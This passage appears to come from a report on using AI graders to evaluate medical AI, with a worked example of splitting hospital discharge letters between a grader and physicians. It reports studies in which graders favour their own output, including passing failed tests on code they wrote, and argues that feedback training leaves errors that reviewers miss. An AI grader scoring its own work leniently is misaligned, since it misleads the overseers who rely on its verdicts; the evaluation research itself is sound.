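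Feng and colleagues had physicians compare pairs of answers, then gave the same pairs to three AI graders. The graders generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others. Physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last, while GPT-5.5 as a grader strongly favoured its own answers. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse. Combining the three graders gave −0.07. These correlations are rough because there were only four systems to rank and the physicians agreed only moderately with each other. Only 1.2% of the physicians emailed took part and finished, and the winning system belonged to the company that sent the email.

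Automated graders can favour their own output even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on programming tasks where software can check whether each test passes. GPT-5 gave correct verdicts 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when it had written the code as when an unrelated model had. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points compared with a majority vote of five graders. Voting by graders from several companies reduced the bias on tasks with checkable answers but didn't remove it.

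Not every study finds this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for graders to score models from their own family more leniently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for it on answers from three models and found differences too small to distinguish from chance. An evaluator should therefore measure the bias, and the simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different company than the system under test. For example, GPT-5.1 got the highest score on NPCBench's consultations, and the main grader was also an OpenAI model. The result may still be right, but it is worth recomputing with another grader.

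### What a grader can and cannot take over

A grader can apply any criteria the experts can write down, without fatigue. It also reproduces the experts' mistakes. If the hospital's labels came only from physicians who were new to the district, the grader would learn to pass letter 37.

Other mistakes come from the AI models themselves, and different models share many of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheap grader was confidently wrong. In at least 82 of them, the median verdict of three larger models was the same wrong answer. Using these models as a second opinion would have made the wrong verdicts look more certain.

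Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found something similar when part of the context was missing. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations, so that a safe reply would usually have to point out the gap or ask a question. Four AI graders judged that 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies handled the gap properly, compared with 52% and 70% for two independent clinicians. The stricter clinician passed only 74% of the 31 replies that all four graders passed. The sample is small, and some shortened messages still contained everything needed for an answer. Still, a grader that is too lenient about missing information is poorly suited to discharge letters, where the dangerous fault is often an omission.

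A grader can't learn a fact about the setting that nobody recorded. If the hospital's label for letter 37 is only "fail", the grader receives a failed letter with the correct drug and dose, and may learn to mark down letters about intravenous antibiotics. If the physician recorded the nurses' rota, the hospital can give the grader that fact along with every letter. The grader still won't have the fact that the daughter is travelling abroad unless somebody records that too. Recording facts also doesn't help with judgements that experts can't explain, as may have happened in the business-proposal study.

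### When the output is beyond the expert's reach

Experts' verdicts no longer work as the standard for a grader when the output is too long or too advanced for the experts to check in the time available. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities. That may be enough time for a short clinical answer, but not for a 60-page report.

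*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how many errors a reviewer catches when it checks only part of a document. An AI reviewer examined AI-written company briefs that contained wrong figures and could look up a limited number of the original figures. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may do better or worse, but a person who checks three figures out of nine can't confirm that the other six are right.

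Experts also miss errors when they review a grader's ratings. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI grader's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Asking an expert to approve a grader's verdicts is therefore a weak check on the grader.

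*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do AI safety research, gives a reason this could get worse. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Reviewers may also have to rush as the volume grows. This is an argument and not a measurement, but it also applies to the letters. If the developer trains its system on physicians' approvals, a later approval by similar physicians is weaker evidence that a letter is safe.

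AI reviewers can point an expert to suspicious passages. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, and the best AI reviewers found 82% of the general errors in astrophysics papers and 84% of those in machine-learning papers. They missed subtle errors more often than blatant ones, so an expert can't assume that an unflagged passage is sound.

Planted errors can also show how much the experts miss. Suppose the hospital hides 20 faults in a set of long patient summaries, and its physicians find 10 of them along with 15 real faults. If real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, the summaries contain about 30 real faults and the physicians missed half of them. The true number is probably higher, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they know about. If an expert runs out of time on a case, the evaluator should treat it as skipped, not as a pass.

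### Dividing the letters between grader and physicians

An automated grader should decide a case alone only if it receives everything the verdict depends on, it has matched experts on held-back cases of the same kind, and missing a fault would matter less than the expert time saved. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly describes AI ratings as an acceptable substitute where the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but not for safety assessments.

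The hospital applies the first condition by sending every letter that relies on a nurse, pharmacy or relative outside the hospital to a physician who knows the district. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 letters go to this physician.

For the second condition, the hospital needs enough bad letters in its test. According to the audit's sample-size table, the grader must catch all 29 of 29 bad letters to rule out a miss rate of 10%. If 17% of letters are bad, the hospital has to hold back about 170 letters. Physicians should also read the letters that the grader fails or is unsure about. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this kind of division, in which a grader's confident verdicts are accepted and the other cases are referred on. Suppose this gives physicians another 200 letters to read, leaving 600 that the grader confidently passes.

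Physicians then read a random 60 of those 600, without seeing the grader's verdict. They read 460 letters in total, which takes 46 hours instead of 100. Suppose they fail 140 of the 400 letters sent to them and three of the random 60. Three in 60 is 5%, or about 30 of the 600, so the estimated failure rate is 170 in 1,000, or 17%. By Wilson's formula, the 600 could plausibly contain from 10 to 82 bad letters, which puts the overall failure rate between 15% and 22%. That is precise enough for most comparisons between two versions of the system, unless their failure rates are close.

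Whether the 600 letters can go to patients unread depends on the third condition. *Counting the Bandages* uses a break-even rule, under which a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the check divided by the cost of a missed error. A physician's check takes six minutes. If the hospital needs ten hours of work to put a bad letter right, ignoring the harm to the patient, the threshold is 6 minutes divided by 600 minutes, or 1%. If physicians would catch only half of the faults, the threshold is 2%.

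The estimated 5% is well above either figure, so a physician should read all 600 letters before they go out. The grader therefore saves the hospital 54 hours in measuring the system but no time in using it. It could save time there too if the letters improve. To show that fewer than 1% of the letters the grader passes are bad, physicians would have to read a random sample of 299 such letters and find none that are bad. That would take about 30 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.
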